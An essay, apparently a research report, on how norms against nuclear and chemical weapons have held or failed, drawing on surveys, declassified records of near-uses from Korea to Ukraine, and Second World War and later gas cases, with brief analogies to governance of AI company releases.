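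Officials don't ignore the public either. Between October 2024 and January 2025, researchers asked 420 American and 406 British government employees, and 103 members of the British parliament, to imagine that they were advising the president or prime minister. In the scenario, Iran had attacked their country's bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 of its troops. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public would support a nuclear response, and others read that 81 percent would oppose it.

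Among the American employees, 57 percent were likely to advise a nuclear strike when the public supported it, against 34 percent when the public opposed it. The figures were 42 and 26 percent for the British employees, and 35 and 19 percent for the members of parliament. The difference among the members of parliament just missed statistical significance in so small a group. In a second scenario, where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, the effect was only about ten percentage points and was statistically significant only among the British employees.

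Most of these participants were far from the top of government, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a real national security adviser would act. The differences between them are more informative. Public approval seems to make officials less cautious, at least before anyone has broken the norm. The public surveys therefore have some bearing on what leaders would do, even though leaders and voters think differently.

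### Answers that cost nothing

Choosing a nuclear strike in a survey kills nobody, so some respondents may do it to express anger at Iran, but would hesitate if they thought a president might act on their answer. *The Trump Taboo Test*, by Gelpi and Assaf, used real proposals from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Trump had said he would consider using nuclear weapons against the terrorist group ISIS and had spoken favourably of more countries acquiring them.

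In the week before the election, 1,567 Americans each read one news story about a Republican politician who criticised the nuclear deal with Iran, supported the spread of nuclear weapons to countries such as Japan, or entertained the idea of a nuclear strike on ISIS. The readers were divided equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The politician was Trump in half the stories and Paul Evans, an invented Senate candidate, in the other half. The Iran story was the comparison, because criticising the deal was an ordinary Republican position that broke no norm.

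If voters held the norm only loosely, Republicans should have followed their party's politician on nuclear use as they did on other issues. On the Iran deal, 78 percent of Republicans who read the politician's criticism said the deal made the world less safe, compared with 57 to 63 percent of those who read one of the other stories. Republicans did not follow on nuclear use, and Trump was no more persuasive than Evans. Support for a strike on ISIS was 43 percent among Republicans who read the story proposing it and 44 percent among those who read about the Iran deal. Support for first use in principle was eight points lower after the ISIS story, though that difference could be chance.

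Only about 170 Republicans read each story, so a real shift of several points could have gone unnoticed. Voters had also heard Trump's views for months, and one more article may have added little. But they had heard criticism of the Iran deal for even longer, and the story about it still changed their views. Support for the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons was less resilient. The share of Republicans who called preventing that spread a "very important" goal fell from 77 to 57 percent after they read the case for letting allies have the bomb, although they did not turn against the principle itself.

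Across all parties, 31 percent supported a nuclear strike on ISIS, far fewer than chose one in the Iran survey. Gelpi and Assaf mentioned moral and practical objections to a strike in their question and gave no number of American deaths, which may account for much of the gap. They tested whether a politician can talk people out of the norm, while Sagan and Valentino tested whether people abandon it to avoid heavy losses. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a norm could well withstand a politician's arguments and still give way in a war with heavy losses.

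The limited evidence from real crises gives no sign that danger makes people more eager to use nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russians' views on using the weapons against NATO countries stayed stable after Russia invaded Ukraine and its leaders made nuclear threats. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that, in a survey carried out during a bombing campaign, the share of Americans with military training who wanted the president alone to control nuclear weapons fell by ten points. Because that question is about who decides, the drop could reflect distrust of one president rather than opposition to nuclear weapons.

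War games have the same weakness as surveys, since the players know that nobody will die, but they come closer to a real crisis. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games designed by Thomas Schelling, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that the crisis showed how realistic the games were.

### What is left of the claim

The surveys still show that many voters would accept a nuclear strike if a president ordered it in a costly war and said it would save soldiers. Public support varies with the options and information people have, so a leader who wanted to break the norm could not count on it, but public opinion might well fail to stop the strike. This does not mean that leaders want to break the norm, and the officials in Pauly's war games mostly did not want to.

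The point about weak public restraint also applies to the board of an AI company, perhaps more strongly. Directors do not stand for election, and most people probably know even less about a model's dangerous capabilities than about the effects of a nuclear bomb. Many people would also like to use the model.

The officials' reluctance applies much less well to AI companies. It came mainly from fear of retaliation and from seeing no need for the weapon, and neither is likely to hold back a company that earns its money from releases. Board members may know more about the risks than the public does, and Logan's results suggest that people with such knowledge are more cautious, but the officers and strategists in Logan's study had no product to sell.

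## What stopped leaders who considered using nuclear weapons?

Unlike the players in Pauly's war games, who faced invented crises, several American presidents had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in real wars. American archives now hold minutes, cables and plans from these near-uses, episodes in which decision makers seriously considered using a nuclear weapon but did not.

The most informative cases are those in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons against an opponent that had none. A leader who held back must have had a reason other than fear of the opponent's nuclear retaliation, such as a moral objection or concern about angering allies. Some deterrence remained even in these cases, because the Soviet Union backed both North Korea and North Vietnam.

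### Korea, 1950 to 1953

China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950 threatened American troops and their allies with defeat. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only the year before and could do little to the United States. The field commander, General Douglas MacArthur, called for using nuclear weapons, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against it. As Tannenwald recounts, they had too few bombs to spare any from defending Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. A State Department official warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster", so the world would react far more strongly to it than to conventional bombing with the same military result. When Truman let slip to reporters that atomic weapons were under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed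 to Washington.

Almost all of these reasons are practical. The best evidence that Truman also had a deeper objection is a story told much later by Dean Rusk, a State Department official at the time. Some of Truman's advisers wanted to destroy a large dam on the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. The air force chief of staff dropped the largest American conventional bomb on it, which barely marked the surface, and reported that only a nuclear weapon would work. Truman refused, even though a nuclear weapon had a clear military advantage in this case. He may also have feared a wider war with China. His aversion was not absolute, because in April 1951 the new commander in Korea received authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

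Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, had fewer scruples. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council*, he said on 31 March that atomic weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory, even though Korea had few good targets. When a civilian consultant urged him to use a couple of them, Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the effect on America's allies would be very serious because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war. He and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons had to be destroyed, but Dulles conceded that they could not use one yet, given world opinion.

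Some objections were purely military. In the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*, General Collins, the army's chief of staff, doubted that atomic weapons would be much use against troops dug in along 150 miles of front, because recent tests had shown that men in good trenches could survive close to an explosion. Another State Department record shows that Eisenhower thought the weapons might still be cheaper than conventional shells for clearing the dugouts.

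The Joint Chiefs presented a plan on 20 May and advised that any bigger offensive would mean extending the war beyond Korea and using the atomic bomb. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* records that Eisenhower's "one great anxiety" was that Soviet aircraft might attack the almost defenceless cities of Japan. The Council nevertheless agreed to use the plan as a general guide if the truce talks failed and the war had to expand. Preparations would have taken until about May 1954, but the talks succeeded and the two sides signed an armistice in July 1953.

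Eisenhower therefore never had to make the final decision. Tannenwald accepts that Chinese forbearance explains part of the outcome, but argues that the emerging taboo gained time by keeping leaders from resorting casually to the bomb. The minutes support a narrower claim, that allied opinion slowed a president who did not share the taboo. Later that year, according to State Department minutes, Eisenhower reminded the Council that it had agreed to use atomic bombs if the Communists broke the armistice. The British and French resisted any automatic use, and State Department minutes record Winston Churchill's conviction that an American first use would cause revulsion around the world.

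Eisenhower came to believe that a nuclear threat, passed to China through India, had helped decide the Korean War. When he told President Lyndon Johnson this in 1965, officials searched the files and found no record of such a specific warning, according to the National Security Archive (2023). But Richard Nixon, who had been Eisenhower's vice president, believed the story and later tried the same method in Vietnam.

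### Vietnam: a study, a siege and an ultimatum

In the spring of 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest using a nuclear weapon now and then, "just to keep the other side guessing". The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* reports that the remark appalled Dyson and three other scientists, who decided to study the matter. All four were working with JASON, a group of academics who advise the US government on defence.

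*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) assessed what nuclear strikes on military targets would achieve if they spared civilians as far as practicable. It deliberately kept moral and political judgements to a minimum. Earlier war games had estimated about 100 enemy casualties per nuclear strike, but only because they forced large armies into intense battles within a few days, whereas in Vietnam the enemy moved in small groups under the trees. Nuclear weapons could block a jungle trail by flattening the forest across it, but the enemy could reopen most trails in a month or two, and "a tree can only be blown down once". Replacing the existing bombing campaign against North Vietnam's supply lines would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. Bridges and airfields were good targets, but hitting them would not reliably end the war.

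The study also examined what would happen if the Soviet Union gave nuclear weapons to the other side. American forces were concentrated in 14 vulnerable bases. A coordinated strike from just outside them, using about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, would have essentially destroyed the American ability to fight in Vietnam. So even an enemy without a bomb of its own posed some risk of nuclear retaliation.

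The JASON study is probably the best evidence for the view that leaders held back because nuclear weapons were of little military use. But Dyson later said in an interview with Web of Stories that the report was meant to strengthen the case against using them. His account doesn't make the calculations wrong, but it shows that people with strong moral objections may write a purely military argument, presumably because they expect it to persuade officers. So historians who find only military reasons in a document can't conclude that its writers had no others. The study did include a short political chapter, which predicted effects that "would be uniformly bad and could be catastrophic", as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*.

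Two years later, North Vietnamese forces massed around the American base at Khe Sanh. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) reconstructs the response from declassified cables. On 1 February 1968 General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the commanders in the region whether it had suitable nuclear targets. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who headed Pacific Command, replied that a secret group in Okinawa was already drawing up a plan, codenamed Fracture Jaw. General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, did not expect to need nuclear weapons, but if the battle changed dramatically, he saw them or chemical agents as "active candidates for employment".

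Johnson had not ordered any of this. Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, wrote to him on 2 February that they should do everything possible to avoid a crisis in which the generals would ask for nuclear weapons. The planning went on for another ten days. It ended only after a senator running against Johnson talked in an interview about demands for nuclear weapons and the press began to speculate. An aide recalled that the president was "extraordinarily upset" and sent word to shut the planning down. The Americans defended Khe Sanh with conventional weapons.

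Johnson almost treated using nuclear weapons as taboo, since he did not even want to be asked about it. Westmoreland treated a nuclear weapon as the next step up in firepower. So a norm can be strong in the person who decides and weak among those who prepare the options. Johnson learned how far the preparations had gone only because of the rumours. The chief executive of an AI company could similarly be unaware that a team is preparing a release the executive assumes nobody wants.

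Nixon wanted his threats to be taken seriously. In the summer of 1969, he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, warned North Vietnam of "measures of great consequence and force" unless it compromised by 1 November. Kissinger set up a staff group to plan a "savage, decisive blow", known as Duck Hook. A planning report from that September included two nuclear options, according to the National Security Archive. One was to close three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos with small weapons that produced little fallout, and the other was to cut two railways to China. *Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal* (Burr and Kimball, 2006) includes a memo in which two of Kissinger's aides insisted that the president decide in advance how far to go, because he could not leave the nuclear question until midway through the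 operation.

The secretaries of defense and state both opposed escalation, and Nixon cancelled Duck Hook between 2 and 6 October. Burr and Kimball list several reasons for his decision. He doubted that the public would support the operation for the three to six months it might take, he expected large antiwar demonstrations in October and November, and his threats had not changed North Vietnam's position. He instead ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert, which also failed to change North Vietnam's position or the Soviet Union's.

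Tannenwald, who wrote before these papers became public, placed the cancellation after the October protests and treated the case as evidence that other people's abhorrence of nuclear weapons constrained Nixon. More recent dating puts the cancellation before the protests, so Nixon was reacting to protests he expected. That is a small correction. A bigger problem is that the demonstrators opposed the war itself and the two secretaries opposed any escalation. Nixon gave up a bombing campaign that included a nuclear option, so the episode is weak evidence of what stopped the nuclear option in particular.

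Nixon returned to the idea of using nuclear weapons in April 1972, during a North Vietnamese offensive. He told Kissinger he was interested in a nuclear bomb as an alternative to bombing the country's dikes, and assumed it would kill fewer civilians. Kissinger and others had reservations, and Nixon settled for conventional bombing and an implied nuclear threat. Concern for civilians, which usually counts against nuclear weapons, was in this case an argument for using one.

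### The Gulf and Ukraine

Before the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, experts feared heavy American losses, especially if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. When Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked about nuclear options in October 1990, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled replying, "Let's not even think about nukes." Military planners examined some nuclear options, but Tannenwald found no sign that political leaders debated them. In December, President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not respond with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. His government still made veiled nuclear threats, though its leaders privately knew they were bluffing.

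Bush's decision is strong evidence of restraint, because he decided in advance not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq broke another norm first. Officials also gave reasons that had more to do with identity than with practical consequences. The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." But the coalition expected to win with conventional weapons, so Bush gave up very little. Tannenwald also suggests that a strong stigma on one weapon can make other destructive methods seem acceptable. In this war, for example, the coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. It also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, which indirectly led to large numbers of civilian deaths.

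Russia's war against Ukraine was a harder test, because in the autumn of 2022 Russia was losing ground. In September President Vladimir Putin called up reservists and threatened to use all available means to defend Russian territory, adding that this was not a bluff. Russia soon claimed four Ukrainian regions as part of that territory. American officials told reporters that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, but the officials saw no sign that Russia was moving such weapons into position.

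Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, but it had powerful supporters. The United States publicly warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, and in early November the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, spoke out against using nuclear weapons or threatening to. Putin said in late October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. Russia bombarded Ukraine's power stations with conventional missiles, and in November it retreated from the city of Kherson without using a nuclear weapon.

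No Russian minutes are available to show what Putin's advisers proposed or how close he came to using nuclear weapons. His stated reasons for restraint concern the usefulness of the weapons and the political consequences of using them, and he may have left out fear of an American response. Ukraine is an important case of restraint during a setback, but it doesn't show whether moral restraint or deterrence was responsible. Russia's threats may have damaged the norm even though it didn't carry them out, because it presented nuclear use as an ordinary option for a country that is losing a war.

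### Three readings of the same documents

Tannenwald searches the records for what she calls "taboo talk", which takes two forms. Some leaders think using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself. Others don't, but see the taboo as a reason against using them because the people around them hold it. She finds mainly the second form in Eisenhower and Nixon, and a good deal of the first in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations and during the 1991 Gulf War.

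Her strongest evidence comes from people who wanted to use the bomb, because they had no motive to invent a norm that stood in their way. General James Gavin complained that the United States had lacked the "moral courage" to strike good targets in Korea with nuclear weapons. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described several hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. Each would use a nuclear explosion to drive metal projectiles or conventional explosives at the enemy, so that the target would feel only conventional effects. In one design, the nuclear explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners opposed them all. Cohen concluded that the "political taboo" was against setting off any nuclear explosive in anger, whatever its type and wherever it was detonated.

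This comes close to an experiment, since Cohen removed most of the harm to the target and the objection remained. But it also fits Paul's idea of a tradition. The planners said they objected on political grounds, and someone who cares only about precedent would also want to keep a line that everyone can recognise. A leader who weighs other people's disapproval against the benefits of using nuclear weapons behaves as Paul expects, so the records on Eisenhower and Nixon support a tradition of non-use at least as well as a taboo. The part of Paul's reading that relies on precedent fits less well, because Tannenwald found little evidence that leaders in the 1950s worried about demonstrating that nuclear weapons were usable. That concern became prominent only in the 1960s.

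The difference between holding a taboo and fearing for one's reputation matters most when a leader can act in secret, because secrecy gives more freedom only to the leader who fears for his reputation. Tannenwald thinks Nixon, who bombed Cambodia secretly, would probably have used tactical nuclear weapons if he could have kept that secret too. Nuclear explosions are very hard to hide, so the difference has rarely mattered for nuclear weapons. It could matter a great deal for AI companies, which can deploy a model internally without telling anyone.

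On the third reading, leaders rarely used the bomb because it was rarely worth using. Assessments by the Joint Chiefs in 1950, Collins in 1953 and the JASON scientists all support this. But people's judgements of the bomb's usefulness were related to their views on the weapon. In Korea, the officers who favoured nuclear use generally found good targets, while those who opposed it found none. Hardly anyone thought there were excellent targets but it would be wrong to hit them. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that low-yield weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields in Vietnam, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the actual war caused.

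Tannenwald goes further and argues that the United States had good conventional alternatives in 1991 partly because decades of stigma against nuclear weapons had pushed it to develop them. This is plausible, but it makes the taboo's effect difficult to test. If a lack of military need also counts as a product of the taboo, almost any case of restraint will count as evidence for that effect.

How much moral reasoning appears in the record also depends on the type of document. Many of the plainest moral statements come from memoirs and interviews, in which former officials had reason to present themselves well. For example, Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, insisted at a 1997 conference that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons, and that using them was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Minutes from the time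 contain more about allies, targets and escalation. But a taboo explains a few entries better than anything else does, such as the notes of a March 1968 meeting on Vietnam, which call atomic weapons "unthinkable" with no evident discussion.

States without nuclear weapons also seem to have expected restraint. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation*, counts five cases in which such states attacked a nuclear-armed opponent, including Egypt and Syria against Israel in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982. The attackers may have relied on a taboo, on their opponent's concern for its reputation, or on nuclear weapons being poorly suited to the war they planned.

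No single explanation covers all the cases. Truman and Johnson seem to have had a personal aversion to using nuclear weapons, while Eisenhower and Nixon did not. Restraint lasted under all four because whenever a president lacked that aversion, allies, voters or poor military prospects discouraged use. The archives contain no clear case of a leader who refused despite having no moral objection, a decisive nuclear option, no fear of escalation and supportive allies. Such a case would be the best evidence that the norm can restrain leaders on its own.

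### What eighty years without nuclear use can prove

We can study only cases in which restraint held. If Eisenhower had used nuclear weapons against China in 1954, scholars might now be using many of the same documents to explain why a norm against them could never have taken hold. The evidence also comes from a handful of decisions, nearly all of them American, because the United States has opened its archives and most other nuclear powers have not. Tannenwald notes that norms may restrain leaders more easily in an open democracy. The decisions were also not independent, since each refusal lengthened the record of non-use that the next president would have had to break.

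A long run of non-use proves little about risk. If the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in war is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through 80 years without any use is (1 − p)⁸⁰.

| Risk of use per year | Chance of 80 years without use | Chance of at least one use in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 18% |
| 3% | 9% | 46% |
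| 5% | 2% | 64% |

If the yearly risk of nuclear use were 1 percent, which hardly anyone would call negligible, the chance of a record of non-use like ours would be about one in two. Even at 3 percent, the chance would be roughly one in eleven. The usual statistical standard rejects an assumption if it makes the observed result less than 5 percent likely. By that standard, the record rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7 percent.

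The record is still informative because it is five times as likely if the risk is 1 percent as it is if the risk is 3 percent. Anyone who first thought the two equally plausible should now strongly favour the lower one. But the record gives little reason to favour an estimate of 0.1 percent over one of 0.5 percent. The calculation also includes accidents and false alarms, which a norm does little to prevent.

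The risk of nuclear use is concentrated in a few crises, so it may be better to count decisions than years. If leaders have seriously considered nuclear use ten times, with a one-in-ten chance of going ahead each time, there was still about a 35 percent chance that they would refuse every time. A fragile norm, one that fails in one of every ten serious tests, could therefore easily have produced the history we have.

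The figures for the next 20 years depend on the future resembling the past, which some scholars doubt. Tannenwald herself had concluded by 2018 that the taboo was weakening. Battistelli and Farruggia wrote in 2025 of its progressive erosion, "partly spontaneous, partly deliberate". They cite the collapse of one arms control treaty after another, and note that the last one limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026. They also cite a shift in German and Dutch opinion in favour of hosting NATO's nuclear weapons. In their own survey in January 2025, however, 81 percent of Italians still said that nuclear weapons were fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them was always wrong.

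Battistelli and Farruggia regard such answers as detached opinions, which can differ from how the same people would react in an emergency. The erosion could also continue even if opinion stays the same because, as Larkin and Goddard argued in 2025, more precise weapons weaken the objection that nuclear use must slaughter civilians. Nixon had already reasoned this way in 1972, when he assumed a nuclear bomb would kill fewer people than a flood.

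## What happens to wartime restraint after someone breaks it?

Evidence about what follows a breach has to come from non-nuclear weapons. Between the world wars, governments singled out three ways of fighting as illegitimate: submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War intending to observe all three limits. Within two months, Germany was attacking British merchant ships almost without restriction, and within about a year, both countries were bombing each other's cities. Neither used gas on the battlefield in Europe, although Germany murdered huge numbers of people with it in its death camps.

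The formal strength of the rules does not explain this order. The submarine rule was treaty law, which both countries had reaffirmed in 1936. It forbade sinking a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. Another treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the first use of gas. No treaty covered bombing, which was limited only by an understanding at the start of the war. If treaties had made the difference, the limit on bombing should have failed first, and the submarine rule should have lasted about as long as the ban on gas.

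### Submarines and bombers

In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) reconstructs how each limit failed or held. Hitler hoped to avoid a war with Britain and the United States, so German submarines sailed with strict orders to spare civilian ships. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner Athenia, and 112 people died. The captain said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. But the ship was lit and was not zigzagging, and he had been close enough to see that it had no guns.

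Hitler and the head of his navy did not believe that a German submarine had done it. Only Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, thought it likely. He had taught his crews to be aggressive and never to miss an opportunity, and they received instructions on sparing civilian ships only on the eve of war.

Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which violated the spirit of the submarine rule. German submariners then cited these measures when they asked their superiors to lift the restrictions. A naval staff paper of 22 September suggested giving "silent approval" to attacks on darkened ships, provided that captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the victims for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order. If it had, nobody could have told from the logs whether an attack was a real mistake or a planned breach.

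British submariners behaved differently. The Royal Navy considered the submarine a weapon for weaker powers and did not train crews to attack merchant shipping. In December 1939 the submarine Salmon met the German liner Bremen, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the law required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine off. Britain did not adopt unrestricted attacks until the spring of 1940.

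The understanding on bombing lasted about nine months. On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident, and on 15 May the British government approved a bombing offensive against Germany. Germany had made clear that its restraint depended on Britain's, yet it did not respond. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had panicked under pressure from the fighting in France. The German air force was organised mainly to support the army and doubted that bombing civilians would break their morale.

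On 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers hit London instead of their targets east of the city, killing four people. The next day Winston Churchill, by then prime minister, called for retaliation, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. The reprisals that followed ended restraint on both sides. Churchill had reason to suspect that the German raid was a mistake, since it was so small. He had already shown an interest in bombing Berlin in July and set 1 September as a planning date. His air force had taught since the First World War that bombing wins wars by destroying the enemy's morale.

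HistoryNet disputes that the London raid was an accident, citing the diary of Hitler's propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, as proof that Nazi leaders had planned it well in advance. If that is right, Britain was responding to a deliberate breach, and the contrast with Germany's patience in May is less striking. But by Legro's account, Hitler was furious and sent the crews to the infantry, which would be odd if they had carried out a plan. Either way, Britain was ready to bomb Berlin before the London raid.

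The bombing rule was also vague. It allowed the bombing of defended cities, so historians still argue about whether the German attacks on Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940 broke it. Each side could therefore believe that the other had broken it first.

Armed forces can also reshape a norm to suit the weapon they want. *Most humane of all weapons* argues that American air officers between the wars adopted the language of sparing civilians to justify precision bombing, which they already favoured. This turned a norm about how many civilians die into one about how carefully crews aim. Safeguards for AI models could change in the same way if companies came to judge a release by the tests they had run rather than by the misuse that followed.

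### Gas incidents that nobody used as an excuse

Gas offered just as many pretexts for escalation. In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, which killed or injured several Germans. The German army assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident for propaganda, apparently because he feared starting a gas war. In the summer of 1941, German units made five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors conceded that a single gas bomb might have fallen, but otherwise ignored the matter.

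Britain was equally reluctant to acknowledge gas attacks. In 1940, after reports that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, the War Office decided not to publicize any such attack. In 1942 the army chose to overlook strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because retaliation might have led to gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer in danger, but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence.

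The worst incident was in December 1943, when German bombers hit an American supply ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate. Legro says about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers. The Allies censored the medical reports, and when they could no longer keep the accident secret, they prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first. At Anzio, a German shell set off a store of Allied gas, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

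Legro argues that each armed service has a culture, a set of beliefs about the right way to fight, which determines how it treats an ambiguous incident. Officers treat the incident as proof of enemy intent and press for a response if the forbidden weapon fits their culture, and look for an innocent explanation if it doesn't. The German army relied on fast movement, and gas slowed its own troops and clogged its supply lines. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with gas, and the air force did not want to give up space on its aircraft to carry gas.

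Legro compares the culture theory with three others across seven episodes, and the culture theory predicts all seven outcomes. A theory that armed forces escalate whenever they have the plans and weapons predicts three. A theory that blames the confusion of battle and one that blames fear of the enemy striking first each predict two and leave one open. Legro developed the culture theory with these episodes in view, which makes its perfect score less impressive. But much of the evidence about culture comes from doctrine and training before the war, so it does not simply restate the outcomes. Culture is harder to separate from usefulness, because gas was awkward for an army that wanted to move quickly.

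### How gas acquired its stigma

Armies may also have found gas awkward to use because the norm had kept them from developing it. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald note that historians usually give three reasons why armies did without gas in the Second World War: fear of retaliation, public and official abhorrence, and lack of preparation. They argue that armies were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition between the wars had stopped them from making gas a standard weapon. They also argue that fear of retaliation deterred the use of gas, but not firebombing or submarine warfare, because people had already set gas apart as a weapon that armies must not use.

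The war in the Pacific is the best evidence for this. Gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and Price and Tannenwald argue that no threat of retaliation could have held the United States back. Their claim may be too strong for 1942, when Britain worried about India, but it is more plausible for the last years of the war. American forces did not use gas, but they burned Japanese soldiers alive in the caves with flamethrowers. Legro cites this as a sign of how illogical such a stigma can be.

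The norm against gas had already recovered from a complete collapse. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed one. The delegates agreed largely because they did not think the ban mattered much. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which the ban on shells did not literally cover. Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces. Within months, Britain and France were using gas too.

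Luck played a large part in the norm's recovery. After the war, chemical companies and gas warfare departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding, which frightened the public into wanting a ban. At the 1921–22 Washington conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed a ban through, although a committee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons. The treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Diplomats found each new ban easy to accept because it seemed only to restate an older one, so even a rule that everyone had broken made it easier to agree on a ban later.

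The norm did not protect everyone equally. The Hague ban applied only to wars between the states that had signed it. When Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, it argued that Ethiopia had not shown itself worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Some observers expected gas to be routine in the next European war, while others thought colonial wars followed different rules, a prejudice that may have helped to contain the breach.

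### Iraq and the 1993 convention

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops for much of the 1980s, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in the town of Halabja. Gas helped Iraq on the battlefield, and the government faced very few consequences for using it. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks on Iran. The Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions, and several Western governments continued to support Iraq.

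Hardly any states followed Iraq in using gas, which suggests that a norm can survive even when a violator goes unpunished. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) describes the Syrian attack of 2013 as the first large-scale gas attack in 25 years. One reason the norm survived may be that Iraq never defended gas as a normal weapon. According to Price and Tannenwald, Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and then said that it supported the general rule but had a right to defend itself. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Western critics, "You are living on a civilized continent." Iraq did not argue, as an American senator still could in the 1920s, that gas was more humane than bayonets and shrapnel.

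In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price suggests that violators who won't acknowledge using gas help to mark it as aberrant. Denial does help the norm's reputation, but it also let Iraq keep using gas for years, so a norm can keep its standing while violations continue to kill people.

Fear of retaliation explains where Iraq used gas. Iraq used it against Iran, which could not respond on anything like the same scale, and against the Kurds, who could not respond at all. In 1991 Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the American-led coalition, which had made veiled nuclear threats. Those threats were a bluff, but Iraq could not know that.

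Governments responded to the use of gas in the 1980s mainly by strengthening the law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect member states, which now include almost every country. Several Arab governments objected to the convention because Israel kept its nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign of the norm's strength, because these governments wanted more weapons banned and did not defend the use of gas.

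### Syria and Ukraine

In August 2013 a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed many hundreds of people. Price (2013) points out in *The World's Red Line* that foreign governments had not acted after more than 100,000 earlier casualties, but they did after this attack. The United States threatened air strikes, then made a deal with Russia under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up the stockpile it declared. Two months after the attack, Price judged that it was reinforcing the taboo against chemical weapons, because both sides in the war denied using gas and Syria had joined the convention.

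That judgement was too hopeful about Syria itself. International investigators later held Bashar al-Assad's government responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. The United States bombed Syrian targets in response in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights. Chemical attacks also spread within the war, as the armed group Islamic State used mustard gas. But no other government began to use nerve agents in battle.

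Verification worked badly against a government that wanted to cheat. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of the weapons Syria had declared, but Syria had kept others. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began to cooperate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026. Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reports that Syria destroyed a first chemical missile from the old programme in November, under OPCW verification.

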